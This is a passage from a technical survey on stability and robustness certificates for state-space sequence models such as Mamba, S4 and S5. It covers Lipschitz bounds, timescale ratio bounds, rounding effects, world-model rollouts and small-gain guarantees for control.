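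*Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) also divides the block into a part before the core, the core, and a part after it. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao introduced the architecture and wrote that most of its parameters are in the input and output projections. In each block that Humphries and Midgley trained, those two projections have 24,576 weights, while the core has 2,048 decay rates.

Blocks with a fixed core are simpler. For example, Orvieto and colleagues build the LRU network from normalization, the recurrence, a gated linear unit (a linear map followed by a multiplicative gate) and a residual connection. Mamba-3 may not need the convolution either. Lahoti and colleagues found that they could replace it because Mamba-3's new write to the state already combines the current signal with the previous one.

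*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) identifies this mixture of parts as the obstacle to proving the stability of a controller that uses Mamba as its predictive model. It sketches how to bound each part separately but leaves a full stability analysis to later work.

### Linear systems alternating with fixed functions

For fixed cores, Bonassi and colleagues describe the whole stack in terms that control engineers already used. A Wiener model is a linear system followed by a static nonlinear function, meaning a function whose output at each step depends only on its input at that step. One SSM layer has this form, apart from a term that passes the input straight through:

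$$y_t = \sigma(C h_t + D x_t) + F x_t.$$

Engineers had mostly used a single Wiener model or several in parallel, whereas an SSM connects them in series. Only the linear cores have memory, so the output of each nonlinear function depends only on its current input.

This separation explains why a stack of stable layers is stable. As shown earlier, two copies of the first core that receive the same inputs converge. Their outputs also converge because $\sigma$ has a bounded slope, so the two copies of the second layer receive inputs whose difference shrinks to zero. The effect of the early differences decays in the second core, and the later differences are small, so the states of its two copies converge as well. The same argument applies to each later layer.

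The proof works for functions with bounded slope, such as tanh and SiLU. It does not cover a multiplicative gate, because changing one factor by 0.01 changes the product by 0.01 times the other factor, which can be arbitrarily large. If normalization caps the factors, the slope is bounded, but the bound depends on the cap.

The functions between the cores also make frequencies harder to interpret. Given a wave of period 16, a stable linear core settles into a wave of the same period, whatever its eigenvalues. Orvieto and colleagues point out that nonlinear functions applied at each step move part of a signal to higher frequencies. For example, squaring a wave of period 16 gives a constant plus a wave of period 8. The second core can then respond to a period that is absent from both the input and the first core's spectrum.

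In return, the network can model systems that a linear one cannot. Bonassi and colleagues trained four-layer stacks, with ten trained eigenvalues per layer, to imitate an electronic circuit that behaves like a damped spring of varying stiffness. On test data similar to the training data, the stacks had errors between 0.73 and 0.81 millivolts, compared with 1.9 for an earlier Wiener model.

### Why the constants multiply with depth

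Stability guarantees that a small input change has a bounded effect, but proving the door property requires a numerical bound on that effect. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can scale the difference between two inputs. For a fixed core that receives bounded inputs, it is the gain from the kernel sum, $\sum_j|k_j|$. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) combines these constants by adding them when a network adds two functions and multiplying them when one function follows another.

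The product of the gains can be far too large. Suppose two cores in series have eigenvalues 0.9 and −0.9 and weights of 1. Each has a gain of 10, so the product is 100. But the first core amplifies constant inputs and the second amplifies inputs that alternate in sign, so no input gets the full gain from both. The kernel of the pair is 1, 0, 0.81, 0, 0.656 and so on, and its sum, about 5.3, is the pair's actual gain.

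If nothing separates the two cores, a verifier can compute the combined kernel and obtain the exact gain. A nonlinear function between them prevents this, because a kernel describes only linear systems. With tanh between them, the simple rule still gives 100, even though tanh hardly changes small signals.

Residual connections add to the growth. If the operations inside a block have Lipschitz constant $K$, adding the block's input raises the constant to at most $1+K$, so $H$ blocks in series have a bound of $(1+K)^H$. *Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (2026) derives a bound of this form for transformers. For $K = 3$, the bound is 4,096 after six blocks and about $2.8\times10^{14}$ after 24. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* uses a weighted average of the input and the block's output instead of their sum. With a weight of 0.1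 on the block's output, the factor per block falls from 4 to 1.2, and the bound for 24 blocks falls to about 80.

Normalization makes the problem worse. Its output is bounded, which helps, but it is very steep at vectors whose entries are almost equal, because it divides by a standard deviation close to zero there. Implementations add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance to keep the division finite. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a normalization layer by its largest gain divided by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 316 for a gain of 1 and the common choice $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$.

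Humphries and Midgley measured how much normalization amplifies small changes in a trained model. They took the size of a change to be its largest entry, which roughly doubles the constant. The amplification was at most 3.9-fold at inputs from their data, but about 653-fold at a constant vector. A bound that holds for every input must allow for the larger figure, even if the network never receives a constant vector.

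### Measuring a timescale change as a ratio

In a gated core, a bound can also grow with the length of the sequence, as the one in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* does unless the timescale has a positive floor. Humphries and Midgley remove the growth by bounding the ratio of the two runs' timescales instead of their difference:

$$|\ln\Delta_t - \ln\tilde\Delta_t| \le \rho.$$

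Mamba computes its timescale as $\mathrm{softplus}(z)$. The slope of $\ln\mathrm{softplus}(z)$ always lies between 0 and 1, so if $z$ changes by at most $\rho$, the timescale changes by at most a factor of $e^\rho$. When $z$ is very negative, the timescale is close to $e^z$, so both the timescale and its absolute change are tiny.

Let $w(x) = 1-e^{-x}$ be the weight that a step puts on its target when $\kappa\Delta_t = x$. The key inequality states that if $\tilde x$ lies within a factor $e^\rho$ of $x$, then

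$$|w(\tilde x)-w(x)| \le (e^\rho-1)\,w(x).$$

The proof compares the slopes of lines drawn from the origin to the curve of $w$:

1. The function $w$ is concave and starts at 0, so the ratio $m(x) = w(x)/x$ falls as $x$ grows.
2. If $\tilde x\ge x$, then $w(\tilde x)-w(x) = \tilde x\,m(\tilde x)-x\,m(x) \le (\tilde x-x)\,m(x)$. The last expression equals $(\tilde x/x-1)\,w(x)$, which is at most $(e^\rho-1)\,w(x)$.
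3. If $\tilde x<x$, then $m(\tilde x)\ge m(x)$, so $w(x)-w(\tilde x) \le (x-\tilde x)\,m(x) = (1-\tilde x/x)\,w(x)$. Since $1-\tilde x/x \le 1-e^{-\rho} \le e^\rho-1$, the same bound holds.

A 10% change in the timescale changes the weight that the step puts on its target by at most 10% of itself. A bound on the absolute change in the timescale does not limit the relative change in the weight in this way. If $\kappa = 1$ and the timescale can change by 0.01, the decay factor can change by almost 0.01 however small the timescale is. At a timescale of 0.0001, this change is about 100 times the weight.

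The bound on the state follows in one step from the earlier formula for the gap $e_t$ between the states of the two runs. The gap is the sum of three terms: the previous gap times $\lambda_t$, the change in the targets times $1-\lambda_t$, and the gates' contribution $(\lambda_t-\tilde\lambda_t)(\tilde h_{t-1}-\tilde c_t)$.

Let $\eta$ now bound the change in the targets, and suppose that the second run's state and targets stay between $-M$ and $M$. The last bracket is then at most $2M$, and the key inequality bounds the difference of the decay factors, so

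$$|e_t| \le \lambda_t|e_{t-1}| + (1-\lambda_t)E, \qquad E = \eta+2M(e^\rho-1).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and $E$, so the gap never exceeds the larger of $E$ and the initial gap, however long the sequence is and however close to zero the timescale comes. If the two runs start from the same state, the initial gap is 0 and the bound is $E$.

Suppose noise in the robot's position sensor changes the timescale of its door memory by at most 10% at every step and leaves the targets, 0 and 1, unchanged. The state and the target are never more than 1 apart, so 1 replaces $2M$ in the formula. The noise therefore changes the memory by at most 0.1 over a walk of any length, and a memory that would be below 0.4 without noise stays below the threshold of 0.5.

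Using the ratio does not help if we know only a floor on the timescale and a bound on the difference. If a timescale of at least 0.01 changes by 0.001, the change is up to 10%, which gives $E = 0.2$ for $M = 1$ and $\eta = 0$. The additive bound with the same floor settles at about the same level. The ratio improves the bound when we derive $\rho$ directly from $z$ instead of from the difference. The theorem is also uninformative once $\rho$ exceeds $\ln 2$, because the gap can never be larger than $2M+\eta$.

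Humphries and Midgley prove a similar bound for the update in Mamba's released code, with a factor of 3 instead of 2. Like the bound on the state itself, it requires an upper limit on the timescale.

### How close the bound is to the true worst case

Humphries and Midgley also construct two runs that come close to the bound. In the second run, the target alternates between $M$ and $-M$. Whenever it is $M$, the first run's timescale is $e^\rho$ times the second's, and whenever it is $-M$, it is $e^\rho$ times smaller. When all timescales are tiny, each state settles near a weighted average of its targets. If both runs have the same targets, these averages are $M\tanh(\rho/2)$ and $-M\tanh(\rho/2)$. Shifting all the first run's targets by $\eta$ adds $\eta$ to the gap, which approaches

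$$\eta+2M\tanh(\rho/2).$$

The timescale term in $E$ is exactly $e^\rho+1$ times the one in this expression, a factor of about 2 for small $\rho$. For $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the construction reaches 0.49 and the theorem gives 1.30.

The true worst case may be the smaller value, though Humphries and Midgley have not proved this. In a numerical search with sequences of up to 1,000 steps, no pair of runs exceeded it. For sequences of at least 300 steps, searches from random starting sequences came within 0.4% of it, so little precision is left to gain for one coordinate.

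### From one coordinate to a whole block

To bound a block, Humphries and Midgley start from a change of at most $\delta$ in every entry of the normalized input at every step. They use interval arithmetic to find the largest value each quantity in the block can take. From these limits, they bound the change in the core's input, then the changes in the write weights, the readout weights and $z$. These bounds determine $\eta$ and $\rho$ for each coordinate, and the theorem then bounds the change in the state. Finally, they carry that bound through the readout, the gate and the output projection. The resulting certificate holds for every input to the block, up to rounding.

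Plain interval arithmetic would lose much more, because it uses only the limit that normalization puts on each entry and ignores the limit on the size of the whole vector. This makes the bound loose once the input projection combines the entries. For example, if a row of the projection has 32 weights of 1 and 32 of −1, and the learned gains are ignored, bounding the normalization and the projection separately gives a maximum of 508, while bounding them together gives 64.

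Interval arithmetic also loses precision in the core, where the decay factor appears twice in $\lambda_t h_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_t)c_t$. A tool that treats the two occurrences as independent combines the slowest forgetting with the strongest write, although no single timescale produces both. For $\kappa = 1$ and timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, this enlarges the bound on the state about 95-fold. Generic interval propagation through one of the trained models gave nearly the same factor.

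The data were about 4.55 million limit order book records from one trading day of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A limit order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a security. Each model had two Mamba blocks and used 100 records to predict the price change over the next 100. One model could only learn timescales between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other used Mamba's softplus. On held-out data, the first model's predictions had a weak rank correlation of 0.13 with the actual price changes.

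The table gives the certified change in a block's output divided by $\delta$, in the limit of small $\delta$. "Additive" means the same certificate with the earlier kind of bound on the timescale.

| Model | Block | Ratio-based | Additive, 5,000 steps | Additive with certified floor, any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited timescale | 1 | 9.3 million | 5.0 billion | 220 million |
| Limited timescale | 2 | 6.1 million | 3.3 billion | 140 million |
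| Softplus | 1 | 18.5 million | 359 billion | $3.9\times10^{26}$ |
| Softplus | 2 | 14.6 million | 287 billion | $4.1\times10^{22}$ |

With the limited timescale, the additive bound is smaller for only about the first 8 steps. In the softplus model, whose certified floor is close to $10^{-21}$, the additive bound is larger at every length.

The ratio-based certificates are much smaller, but they are still too large to use. A certificate of 9.3 million means that a change of one millionth in the normalized input could move the block's output by up to 9.3. To estimate the blocks' actual sensitivity, Humphries and Midgley used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging input changes on four held-out windows at each length, from 10 to 5,000 steps. For $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the certificates were between 306,000 and 3.23 million times larger than the largest effect they found. A better search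 might find larger effects, so the certificates may be less loose than these ratios suggest.

The attacks support a bound that is independent of length. Between 10 and 5,000 steps, the largest effect they found grew 1.4- to 7.3-fold, while the additive bound without a floor grew at least 445-fold.

### Where the slack arises

Humphries and Midgley then compared the certified bound after each stage with the largest change that random perturbations of the input produced there. For the first block of the model with the limited timescale, the ratios were:

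| After | Certified bound divided by largest change found | Factor added |
|---|---|---|
| Core's input | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Write weights | 134 | 16 |
| Targets | 537 | 4 |
| State | 15,400 | 29 |
| Readout | 324,000 | 21 |
| Gate and output projection | 46.5 million | 144 |

The final ratio is higher than the one for the attacks because random perturbations are not chosen to produce the worst case. In all four blocks, the gate and the output projection together added the largest factor, between 98 and 147. The certificate assumes that every channel has its largest possible readout and gate value at once. At the output projection, it then adds the changes in 128 channels as if they all pushed in the same direction, although in practice many probably cancel.

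The state update added a factor of 18 to 39. Little of this can come from the theorem, which is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible bound for small changes. The rest probably comes from the theorem's inputs. $M$ is the largest target the interval bounds permit, while the states and targets in a real run may lie much closer together. Random perturbations also fall short of the worst case.

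The looseness mostly disappears around a known input. For each recorded window, Humphries and Midgley replaced the worst-case values with the actual ones and bounded the effect of small changes around them. For $\delta$ up to $10^{-4}$, this bound was at most 12.7 times the largest effect the attacks produced. Leaving out the ratio-based limit on the timescale changed the bound by at most 0.034%, because a bound on the timescale's ratio and a bound on its difference are almost the same when the timescale at every step is known.

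A verifier could therefore show with fair precision that small sensor errors would not change the model's predictions along one recorded walk of the robot. But the door property covers every sequence of actions, so a proof of it cannot use recorded timescales or gate values.

Each certificate also covers only one block. For the limited-timescale model, multiplying the values for its two blocks gives about $6\times10^{13}$, and the normalization between them can increase this by a factor of several hundred. Humphries and Midgley did not calculate a bound for the whole network.

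### Rounding and machine-checked proofs

Computing the recurrence adds a small rounding error at each step. In a stable core, these errors decay along with the state, so the total stays below about $1/(1-\lambda_{\max})$ times the error of one step, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest decay factor. This multiplier is about 1,100 in the model with the limited timescale. Humphries and Midgley estimate that with 32-bit numbers the total error is at most about $0.0002M$ per run.

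This is small, but so are the certified changes in the state for $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The combined rounding errors of the two runs exceeded the certified change in 49% of the coordinates in one block and 61% in the other. A certificate for such small input changes therefore needs an additional term for rounding.

Rounding can also turn a decay factor into exactly 1. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, this happens to any factor above about 0.998, including those of the slowest coordinates in the model with the limited timescale. In 32-bit arithmetic, it happens when $\kappa\Delta_t$ is below about $3\times10^{-8}$. The interval bounds for the softplus model allow $\kappa\Delta_t$ to be near $10^{-21}$.

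The update is then no longer a weighted average, so the theorem does not apply. If the code computes the weight on the target as $1-\lambda_t$, that weight becomes 0 and the coordinate freezes. If the code computes the weight separately, inputs accumulate in the coordinate without decaying. With a weight of 0.001, a target of 1 and a state stored in 32 bits, the coordinate passes 1 after about 1,000 steps, although the exact state would always stay below 1.

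Halloran and colleagues report that Mamba language models stay close to their full-precision versions when fine-tuned partly in 16-bit arithmetic, even if the fine-tuning changes only a small share of the parameters. Some transformers diverged sharply under the same conditions. These results suggest that rounding rarely matters in ordinary use. But they describe average behaviour, so they could miss a rare sequence that keeps a rounded decay factor at 1 for thousands of steps.

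Humphries and Midgley checked only part of the argument in Isabelle, a proof-checking program. They verified that the exact update is a weighted average, that the state stays within the interval of its targets, and that normalization limits each entry, along with part of the joint bound on normalization and projection. They did not check the key inequality, the theorem about the gap or the construction of the near-worst case in Isabelle. Ordinary Python code computes $M$ and the certificates for a trained model. They tested this code but did not verify it, and it does not round its results outward, so its certificates are not fully rigorous even for the exact recurrence.

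## What happens when a world model runs on its own predictions?

The certificates so far assume that the inputs come from outside the model. In a rollout, which researchers often call imagination, the inputs come from the model's own predictions and from a policy, a function that chooses the agent's actions based on the model's memory.

### One step of a rollout

Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, describe this loop for S5WM, a world model for racing drones with S5 cores. The model first reads some real observations, which set its starting state. Each imagined step then has four parts:

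1. A small network combines the previous latent $z_{t-1}$ (a short code that stands for one observation) and the previous action $a_{t-1}$ into an input $x_t$.
2. The linear cores update their states by $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$, and the nonlinear layers around them compute an output $y_t$.
3. From $y_t$, the model computes a probability distribution over the next latent and draws $z_t$ from it. Further small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.
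4. The policy computes a distribution over actions from $y_t$ and $z_t$ and draws $a_t$.

During training, the latents are computed from recorded observations and the actions come from the same recording, so all inputs are known in advance and a computer can process the whole sequence in parallel. To make this possible, the encoder in S5WM computes each latent from the current observation alone. Dreamer's encoder also takes the memory as input, which creates a loop even in training. Because a single camera image does not show everything that matters, Krinner and colleagues added the last three actions to each observation.

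In a rollout, $x_t$ depends on $y_{t-1}$, so the steps have to run one after another and can't be computed in parallel. The same dependence also makes the loop nonlinear.

### How well linear cores work as world models

*Facing Off World Model Backbones* (Deng, Park and Ahn, 2023) introduced S4WM, the first world model of this kind, which uses S4 layers where Dreamer has a nonlinear gated network. The paper compared it with Dreamer's memory and a transformer that cached 128 earlier steps. Each model was given the observations from a scripted agent's walk through a maze, then predicted the images along a second walk from the actions alone. In a maze with four rooms, after 501 observed steps, S4WM's mean squared error over 500 imagined steps was 44, compared with 219 for Dreamer's memory and 224 for the transformer. With ten rooms and 900 imagined steps, S4WM's error rose to 224, and none of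 the models predicted well.

Another task required the models to track which keys the agent had picked up and used on doors. Over 654 imagined steps, S4WM had an error of 0.10, compared with 6.3 and 9.2 for the others. The transformer was better at recalling a place after the agent was moved there without warning, but only in the smallest maze. S4WM was the fastest to train, though Dreamer's memory generated imagined steps faster. A script chose the actions in these tests, so only the predicted latents were fed back into the model, and Deng and colleagues did not train a policy inside it.

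Krinner and colleagues built S5WM by replacing the gated network in DreamerV3 with S5 layers and keeping most of the rest. When the drone received its exact position and speed, training the world model took as little as a tenth of the time, and the whole training process ran up to four times faster. With camera images, world-model training was at most four times faster and the whole process at most twice as fast, because processing the images took up more of the time. The resulting policies flew about as well as DreamerV3's. On a real drone, S5WM's best lap on the harder track took 4.87 seconds, compared with 4.92 for DreamerV3, and both systems completed every lap. They also found S5WM more sensitive to its settings, which they suspect comes from the rigidity of a linear core.

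Two other models use gated cores. *Drama* (Wang, Dusparic and colleagues, 2024) used Mamba-2 in a world model with 7 million parameters. *GLAM* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ran two Mamba modules side by side, one on the last 16 steps and one on the last 4. Both teams tested their models on Atari100k, a set of 26 video games in which the agent may take only 100,000 steps per game, less than two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player.

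| World model | Memory | Mean and median in Wang and colleagues | Mean and median in He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | nonlinear gated network | 125%, 49% | 112%, 49% |
| STORM | transformer | 127%, 58% | 122%, 58% |
| Hieros | S5 | not listed | 120%, 56% |
| Drama | Mamba-2 | 105%, 27% | not listed |
| GLAM | two Mamba modules | not listed | 131%, 62% |

The two papers' means for DreamerV3 differ by 13 points, which is more than GLAM's lead over STORM. The means depend heavily on Boxing and Krull, which account for about half of the total for both Drama and GLAM. Drama compares better with DreamerV3 when the models are similar in size. The DreamerV3 in the table has 200 million parameters, and a 12-million-parameter version had a mean of 37%. However, part of Drama's score comes from a new way of choosing training data, and its mean was 80% without it.

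GLAM's advantage probably does not come from Mamba alone. In a test on four games, two plain Mamba modules side by side scored lower than two plain transformers in every game. He et al. attribute GLAM's advantage to its design, in which one module reads the changes between successive latents.

Linear cores train faster than Dreamer's memory, and in most of these comparisons they predict or play about as well as the alternatives or better. These are practical reasons to use them, but none of the comparisons tested whether their rollouts are easier to analyse.

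### The spectrum no longer decides stability

Take a core with a single coordinate, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$, and replace everything else in the loop by one function, $x_t = \tanh(k\,h_{t-1})$. The number $k$ sets how strongly the next input depends on the current state. The rollout then follows

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\tanh(k\,h_{t-1}).$$

The core's eigenvalue is 0.5 for every $k$. So when the inputs come from outside, the memory is stable, has one resting state for each constant input, and loses half of its content at every step. But the memory's behavior depends on $k$ when the model runs on its own predictions.

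A resting state of the loop satisfies $h = \tanh(kh)$. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the only solution is 0, and every rollout converges to it because each step multiplies the distance from 0 by at most $0.5 + 0.5k$. At $k = 4$, small deviations from 0 grow by a factor of about $0.5 + 0.5\cdot4 = 2.5$ per step. There are two stable resting states, at about 0.9993 and −0.9993, and every rollout that does not start exactly at 0 converges to one of them. The core's memory length is only 1.4 steps because it loses half of its state per step, but the loop can store one bit forever.

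If $k$ is negative, the loop can oscillate, although a positive eigenvalue such as 0.5 cannot produce an oscillation by itself. At $k = -4$, the loop settles into a cycle between 0.26 and −0.26.

Linearization explains why. Let $g$ be the function that computes the next input from the current state, so that $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bg(h_{t-1})$. Near a given state, small deviations evolve according to the matrix

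$$J = A + B\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}.$$

The core's eigenvalues are those of $A$, but the stability of the rollout depends on $J$. Pole placement, a standard result of control theory, shows that if the inputs can move the state in every direction, a suitable linear feedback can give $J$ any spectrum that a real matrix can have, whatever the spectrum of $A$. For example, if the core has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and input weights of 1, the feedback $x = -18.1\,h_1 + 16.4\,h_2$ gives the loop eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$, so the state oscillates with a period of four steps without decaying.

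When the audio generator failed, the trained S4 matrix itself was unstable, and checking its eigenvalues would have found the problem. Here the matrix passes that check, but the loop can still be unstable.

Feedback also lets small errors grow. At $k = 4$, two rollouts that start at 0.0001 and −0.0001 reach 0.61 and −0.61 after ten steps, the length Krinner and colleagues chose for the imagined rollouts that train their policies. If both rollouts instead received the same outside inputs, their difference would halve at every step and shrink to about 0.0000002. Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the persistent problems of world models, and Krinner and colleagues note that such errors limit how long a useful rollout can be.

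Feedback can also improve a model's memory. If one press opened the robot's door permanently, a stable fixed core by itself could retain information about the press only for a limited time, but the loop at $k = 4$ can hold "open" at 0.9993 for as long as the rollout runs. This memory depends on the trained nonlinear functions as well as the core, so the core's decay factors alone will not reveal it. GLAM's Mamba modules, for example, process only the last 16 steps, so older information can survive only if the predicted latents carry it forward.

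Finding the resting states of a real model's rollout requires the numerical search that Sussillo and Barak used for nonlinear networks and, as in their work, we can't be sure the search has found them all. If the policy or the latents are random, there is the further problem that the rollout has no fixed points in the ordinary sense.

### A box that holds under every policy

Although the spectrum does not settle the stability of a rollout, it still helps to bound the states if the inputs are limited in size. If the core is diagonal and stable, and no input can add more than $\beta_i$ in absolute value to coordinate $i$ in one step, the bound from the earlier sections applies. A coordinate that starts within $\beta_i/(1-|\lambda_i|)$ of zero then never leaves that range. This requires no assumption about the policy, the latents or how they depend on the state, so the limits hold for every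 policy, including one trained later. Together they define an invariant set, which we call a box, although each complex coordinate is limited to a disc. The observations that the model reads before the rollout obey the same limit on inputs, so a state that starts at zero is already in the box when the rollout begins.

S5WM resets its state when it predicts the end of an episode. The argument still holds, because the state after a reset consists of a single write and is within the limits.

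A Mamba coordinate's state stays between the smallest and largest targets, so its decay factor does not need a limit. For the released code, this bound still requires an upper limit on the timescale, as before.

The box argument applies only if the inputs are bounded, which depends on the model. In Drama, the latents and actions are both discrete, so only finitely many vectors can enter the sequence model, and the largest of them gives a bound. S5WM's policy samples its actions from a Gaussian, which is unbounded, so the action, or the vector computed from it, must be clipped or normalized first.

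In the tanh example, the input never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the write never exceeds 0.5, and the box is the interval from −1 to 1 for every $k$. This interval contains the single resting state at $k = 0.5$, both stable resting states at $k = 4$, and the oscillation at $k = -4$, so it does not show whether a memory forgets or stores a bit forever.

A safety property usually depends on such differences. A useful model of the robot's room must be able to predict an open door and to predict the robot in the zone, so the box must include states that mean each of these. If different coordinates store these two facts, the box contains every combination of them, including the forbidden one, where the door is open while the robot is in the zone. The box can then prove the door property only if the model can never predict an open door or can never place the robot in the zone.

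A stronger proof needs an invariant set that relates the two facts. Take the Mamba memory from earlier, in which a press sets the state to almost 1 and every other step multiplies it by $e^{-0.01}$. Let $d$ be the smallest number of steps in which the robot can walk from the switch to its current position. Then the memory $m$ always satisfies

$$m \le e^{-0.01\,d}.$$

At the switch, $d = 0$ and the bound is 1. Each step away multiplies the memory by $e^{-0.01}$ and raises $d$ by at most 1, so the inequality still holds. As before, if the zone is at least 70 steps from the switch, the memory there is below the threshold of 0.5, and the model predicts a closed door whatever the policy does.

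When the positions come from sensors, $d$ rises by at most 1 per step because of how fast the robot can move. In a rollout, the model predicts the position too. If it predicts that the robot jumps from the switch into the zone, the proof fails even though the memory behaves exactly as described. A verifier must also show that the model never predicts such a jump, or a press when the robot is away from the switch. These are claims about the nonlinear functions that turn the state into the next latent, and the linear core does not help to prove them.

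World models that sample discrete latents commonly compute the probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every option a probability above zero. In principle, the model can then sample any jump, so a guarantee that something never happens has to be weakened to a small upper bound on its probability.

In a random version of the tanh loop, the input is 1 with probability $(1+\tanh 4h)/2$ and −1 otherwise, so its average equals $\tanh 4h$. If the state is 1, an input of −1 has a probability of about 0.00034 per step and moves the state to 0, from which the loop is equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least one such error is about 0.5% over 15 steps and 28% over 1,000 steps. A short rollout may therefore meet a probabilistic requirement that a long one does not, although the state stays between −1 and 1 in both.

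### Keeping the gain of the loop below one

A different kind of guarantee limits how strongly signals can grow as they pass around the loop. Measure the size of a signal $y$ by $\lVert y\rVert_2$, the norm in the error bound for balanced truncation, and call its square the signal's energy. A system has an $\mathcal L_2$-bound $\gamma$ if

$$\lVert y\rVert_2 \le \gamma\,\lVert x\rVert_2 + b$$

for every input $x$, where $b$ depends only on the starting state. The smallest such $\gamma$ is the system's $\mathcal L_2$-gain. For a fixed core, it equals the largest factor by which the core amplifies a steady wave of any frequency. For the real part of the rotating memory from earlier, this is the factor of about 50 that a smooth wave reaches, not the kernel sum of about 63.

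The small-gain theorem, as Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) state it in *Free Parametrization of L2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control*, covers two systems that feed each other. If their bounds satisfy $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$ and the loop has a unique solution, then both signals have finite energy. To see why, substitute one bound into the other. With $\lVert y\rVert_2 \le \gamma_1\lVert x\rVert_2 + b_1$ and $\lVert x\rVert_2 \le \gamma_2\lVert y\rVert_2 + b_2$, we get

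$$\lVert y\rVert_2 \le \frac{b_1+\gamma_1 b_2}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2}.$$

The calculation applies to the first $T$ steps for any $T$, and the result does not depend on $T$, so it holds for the whole infinite signal. A signal with finite energy must fade to zero.

In the tanh example, the core scales a constant input by 1 and any varying signal by less, so its gain is 1. The function $\tanh(kh)$ has gain $|k|$, so the condition is $|k| < 1$. For positive $k$ this is almost exact, because two more resting states appear as soon as $k$ exceeds 1.

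For negative $k$ the condition is stricter than necessary. Negative feedback can destabilize this core only through signals that change sign at every step, and the core shrinks those signals to a third of their size. The loop therefore stays stable until $k$ falls to −3, but the theorem gives no guarantee below −1 because it uses only the core's largest gain.

The condition has a drawback for world models. If the loop's signals always fade to zero, the model ends in the same state whatever happened before. This suits a physical system that comes to rest, such as a damped spring, but not a room in which pressing a button once opens a door permanently. A variant of the theorem that applies to differences between signals, and shows that two rollouts converge, has the same drawback. The model can still forget slowly, but a core with a long memory tends to have a large gain. If the eigenvalue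 is 0.99 and the input and output weights are 1, the gain is 100, so the rest of the loop must have a gain below 0.01.

### Fixing the gain for every parameter value

Training can push the gain of an ordinary SSM to any value. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) prevents this with a construction that turns any list of real numbers into a network whose $\mathcal L_2$ gain stays within a bound chosen in advance. An optimizer can change the numbers freely without breaking this bound, much as the LRU's double exponential keeps its eigenvalues stable for all parameter values.

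A fixed core has an $\mathcal L_2$-bound $\gamma$ exactly when some positive definite matrix $P$ satisfies an inequality in $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ and $\gamma$. Massai and colleagues give two ways to build cores that satisfy it. The first can produce almost every such core whose state, input and output have the same size, but its matrix $A$ is dense, so the eigenvalues cannot be read from the parameters and the steps cannot run in parallel. The second keeps the LRU's diagonal matrix but computes $P$ from the eigenvalues by a fixed formula, which excludes some cores that meet the bound.

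Massai and colleagues then multiply the bounds of the layers, as in the earlier calculation for residual blocks. A layer whose core has bound $\gamma_i$ and whose nonlinear function has Lipschitz constant $\zeta_i$ contributes a factor of $1+\gamma_i\zeta_i$, and the first and last linear maps contribute their norms. They scale the last map so that the product equals the bound chosen for the whole network.

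The result is valid but can be conservative. With three layers and $\gamma_i\zeta_i = 1$ for each, the product is 8. If the layers together never amplify a signal more than twofold, the finished network reaches at most a quarter of its permitted gain.

The restriction also affected single cores. Massai and colleagues trained dense and diagonal cores to imitate a linear system with eight state coordinates and a gain of 3, using nine upper bounds, between 1 and 12, on the core's gain. The dense core had a much lower error at every bound, and it recovered the correct gain when the bound was somewhat above 3. The diagonal core's gain stayed well below 3 even when the bound was loose.

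One study compared two complete networks, each with about 1,400 parameters, on Cascaded Tanks, a standard test in which a model predicts the water level in two connected tanks that can overflow.

| | Dense core | Diagonal core |
|---|---|---|
| Test error (root mean square) | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 0.430 ± 0.140 |
| Training time | 83 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Approximate rank among published results | 6th | 16th |
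| Eigenvalues visible in the parameters | no | yes |

Training could adjust the overall bound in this test, so the results do not show how much accuracy a model would lose with a fixed, tight bound. The core that treats the gain more tightly also has a spectrum that is harder to read.

Zakwan and colleagues used the diagonal version as a controller for wheeled robots. They computed a gain of 18.573 for the robots and limited the controller's gain to about 1/18.57, so that the product of the two gains would stay below 1. In simulation, four robots reached their goals without hitting each other or the obstacles. Zakwan and colleagues saw no appreciable loss of expressivity, but the experiment did not include an unconstrained controller for comparison.

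In this example's equations, each robot's position is its previous position plus its movement, so a single push shifts it permanently. The position signal then has infinite energy although the push had finite energy, so the system has no finite gain. The reported gain of 18.573 may belong to a modified system, such as one with an additional stabilizing controller. The controller's stated bound, $1/(18.57+0.001)$, also makes the product of the two gains slightly larger than 1, probably because of a rounding error. Even a correct small-gain proof would guarantee only stability. The robots avoided collisions because the training cost penalized collisions, and the theorem does not guarantee that they always will.

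Zakwan and colleagues point out that the method requires an upper bound on the gain of the controlled system, and that simulations or measurements usually give only lower estimates, which cannot support a proof. For a learned SSM, a valid bound can be computed from the parameters. One could therefore build a world model from L2RU layers and train a policy with a matching bound, so that the loop between policy and model is stable by construction. The proof would not cover the policy in the real environment, which may have a larger gain than the model. Zakwan and colleagues leave the use of their controllers in model-based reinforcement learning to future work.

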